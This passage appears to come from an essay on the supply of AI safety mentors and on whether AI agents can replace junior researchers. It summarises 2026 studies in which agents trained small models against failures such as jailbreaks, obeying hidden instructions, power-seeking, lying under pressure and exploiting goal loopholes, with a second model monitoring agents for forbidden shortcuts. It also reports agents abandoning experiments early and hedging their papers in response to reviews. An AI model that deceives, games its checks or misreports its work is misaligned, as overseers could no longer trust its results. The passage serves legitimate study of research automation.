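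The model leaves out mentors from other fields, like Murfet. If outsiders equal to 5% of existing mentors joined every year, growth in the first row would rise from 5% to 9%. Outsiders and experienced researchers who had never mentored before probably explain why applications to mentor at MATS have grown so much faster than any row of the table. Once most of those willing to mentor have applied, growth will depend more on former fellows. About 44% of fellows would have to become mentors to sustain Kidd's 25% a year from fellows alone, with the other inputs unchanged.

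A high rate of employment soon after a fellowship doesn't guarantee more mentors later, because fellows have to stay for years and get the chance to supervise. New organisations can help with both if they hire former fellows and keep them. A six-month contract gives a fellow a job but may end long before they can train anyone else, so a funder who wants more mentors in 2030 might do better to fund one junior researcher for three years than six for six months each.

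## Automated research and the demand for junior researchers

Paying a junior researcher for three years makes less sense if AI systems can soon do a junior's work. Many newcomers start by running experiments that someone else designed, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) can now do much of this work. If agents take over the experiments, the supply of useful research will depend more on people with skills that agents lack.

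In the summer of 2026, two groups published tests of how well agents do AI research, both mainly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did very well in one study and badly in the other, and the difference between the tasks suggests which human skills are still scarce.

### Correcting ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models: agreeing with users' mistakes (sycophancy), complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, lying under pressure, making claims their sources didn't support, showing social bias, revealing private information, exploiting loopholes in their goals, and hiding their uncertainty. The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably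 Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate because standard tests (benchmarks) already existed for these failures.

Five agents worked on one failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. A second AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, posted the result for the other agents, and tried again.

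The score for each benchmark was

share of gap closed = (new result − original result) ÷ (perfect result − original result).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of progress on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

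For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then carried out the training. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. If that average is the elapsed time for a five-agent team, the model fees were about $130, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. Neither figure includes computing costs or the work of building the system.

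Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them. The agents tested about 150 methods per failure and saw a score each time. Taking the best of 150 scores also overstates the agents' performance, since some of the variation between scores is luck.

The results for deception suggest that repeated testing helped the agents more than better ideas did. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human method, so the best human method must have closed roughly 60 to 70% of the gap. At their core, both methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked neutrally. One researcher had found most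 of the solution without running an experiment.

Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's proposal in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The scores were similar, so the proposals did not help. But all the agents had read the published literature, so even those without a proposal were building on human ideas.

People had chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules, and another experiment shows how much the results depended on the benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one test of obedience to hidden instructions, the agents' method closed 71% of the gap on that test. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second test and made the model worse on a third. Someone relying on the first test alone would have thought the problem mostly solved.

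An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, ran into the same difficulty. The team had agents train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by training without correct answers, while methods that two of the researchers had tuned for a week recovered 23%. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The team concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

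### Two open research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers instead of a benchmark to improve. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data that a model analyses start to differ from earlier ones. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper, which one of the original paper's authors then reviewed.

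The agents did all the engineering the research needed. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

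The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The problems began when experiments failed. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets and dropped them all within 14 hours. With more than four days left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could work.

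AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same reasons the human reviewers gave later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well, which used up its budget in about two days but made many of the same mistakes.

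Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The agents also had to submit something, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed.

Kirgis and colleagues did not give the questions to a new fellow for six days, a comparison that would matter more for junior hiring. The original authors had worked on their papers for months, and most newcomers would probably also fail to write a NeurIPS paper in six days. The rejections therefore show that agents couldn't replace the experienced authors, but an agent might still do as well as a junior researcher.

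Since both studies used the same model, the type of task probably explains much of the difference in results. When people provide a reliable score, an agent can try 150 methods and keep the best without knowing in advance which are promising. Without such a score, someone has to decide whether a bad result comes from a bad idea or a badly designed experiment. The agents judged this poorly, even though they had plenty of time and money left.

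More automated research could also create more work for the people who make such decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that on some alignment problems, agents may make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The faults in the NeurIPS papers were obvious to their reviewers, but if errors are subtler, an organisation that produces ten times as many results may need far more expert checking before it can rely on any of them.

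One of the two reviewers, David Africa of Britain's AI Security Institute, had already expected this division of labour. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), written in March, he predicted that agents would do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, and he advised against hiring or funding people mainly for that work. He thought the bottleneck was turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which questions mattered, and he didn't expect AI to replace human judgement in this within 18 months. Because he reviewed the work himself, his view doesn't independently confirm the NeurIPS result.

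### Employers' forecasts

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected a similar change. Some teams at the leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that agents were starting to build entire software features. Senior engineers got more out of the agents because they noticed when code was badly designed and told the agent how to correct it. Juniors often accepted whatever the agent produced, and someone later had to rewrite it.

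Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030). They thought research taste, strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems would matter more. These are forecasts, and the comparison of seniors with juniors concerns engineering. The seniors' advantage would shrink if agents got better at checking their own code.

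Zurek also expects the need for juniors to keep falling, but that review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, again relies on MATS. None of these sources shows that employers have already cut junior research posts. A better test would be to follow the same organisations for several years and record how many juniors they hire per senior researcher.

### Newcomers with less supervision

AI tools could instead make juniors easier to employ. A newcomer can ask a model to explain a paper, find a bug or criticise a draft, and go to her mentor only when she still needs help. In the earlier example, each junior needed four hours of supervision a week. If AI tools halve that, a senior researcher with ten hours can supervise five juniors instead of two.

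But the same senior could supervise agents directly. If checking an agent's project takes one hour a week, a senior with ten hours a week could supervise ten projects without any juniors. Reducing supervision time therefore helps newcomers only if a junior working with agents produces more per hour of a senior's time than agents do alone. A junior might, if she can recognise bad experiments and abandon them before a senior has to look at them.

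Some evidence suggests that newcomers can do well with these tools. Chen led the Anthropic study on automating safety research while a fellow in a training programme. But Anthropic chooses its fellows carefully, and Chen had two experienced co-authors, so the study is weak evidence of how a typical newcomer would do with less help. The runs that began with human ideas are also relevant, because if guidance from researchers with a few years' experience adds nothing on a well-measured problem, a junior with good agents might do as well on it as a more experienced colleague.

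The AI reviews in the NeurIPS study are more mixed evidence. They included many of the flaws the experts found, so a newcomer could get useful criticism without waiting for a mentor. But they listed the most serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. A newcomer could easily do the same, so she would still need a mentor to tell her which flaws meant starting again, though that might take only a few minutes a week.

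A fellowship could test whether fellows with AI tools need less mentoring by giving all of them the same tools and randomly assigning half of them fewer hours with their mentors. Experts who didn't know which group each fellow belonged to could then rate the research. If the two groups did equally well, mentors could take on more people. The programme should also give the fellows a new problem afterwards to work on without a mentor, because someone who finishes a project with an agent's help may not have learned to choose the next one.

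### Where future senior researchers would come from

Running experiments is also part of a junior's training. Someone who spends a month on an idea that fails learns to recognise similar ideas earlier, and this is probably one of the main ways people acquire research taste. Employers already had little reason to train juniors who might leave before they could supervise others, but they at least got useful experiments in the meantime. If agents can run those experiments for a few dollars an hour, the employer still bears the cost of training and gets much less in return.

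A cut in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of senior researchers. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, of whom 5% leave each year, and juniors hired three years earlier replace them. If employers stop hiring juniors in 2027, the number of seniors stays the same until 2030, because earlier recruits are still moving up. If employers notice the problem in 2030 and resume hiring, they get no new seniors until 2033, when about 86 are left. Recruiting experienced scientists from other fields could fill some of the gap, but that has also proved difficult.

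Agents might also shorten the three years. A fellow who used to test two ideas in a summer could test 20 and learn from ten times as many choices. This would work only if she made the choices herself, predicted the results and found out why any predictions were wrong. If she let the agent choose, she would finish the project but get little practice in judgement.

Whether to keep training juniors depends on how soon AI acquires judgement as well. If agents can choose good research questions by 2028, juniors hired in 2027 will finish their training too late to relieve the shortage of seniors. If agents still can't do this in 2035, the field will badly need those people. Continuing to hire juniors protects the field in that second case, but it takes senior researchers' time as well as money for salaries.
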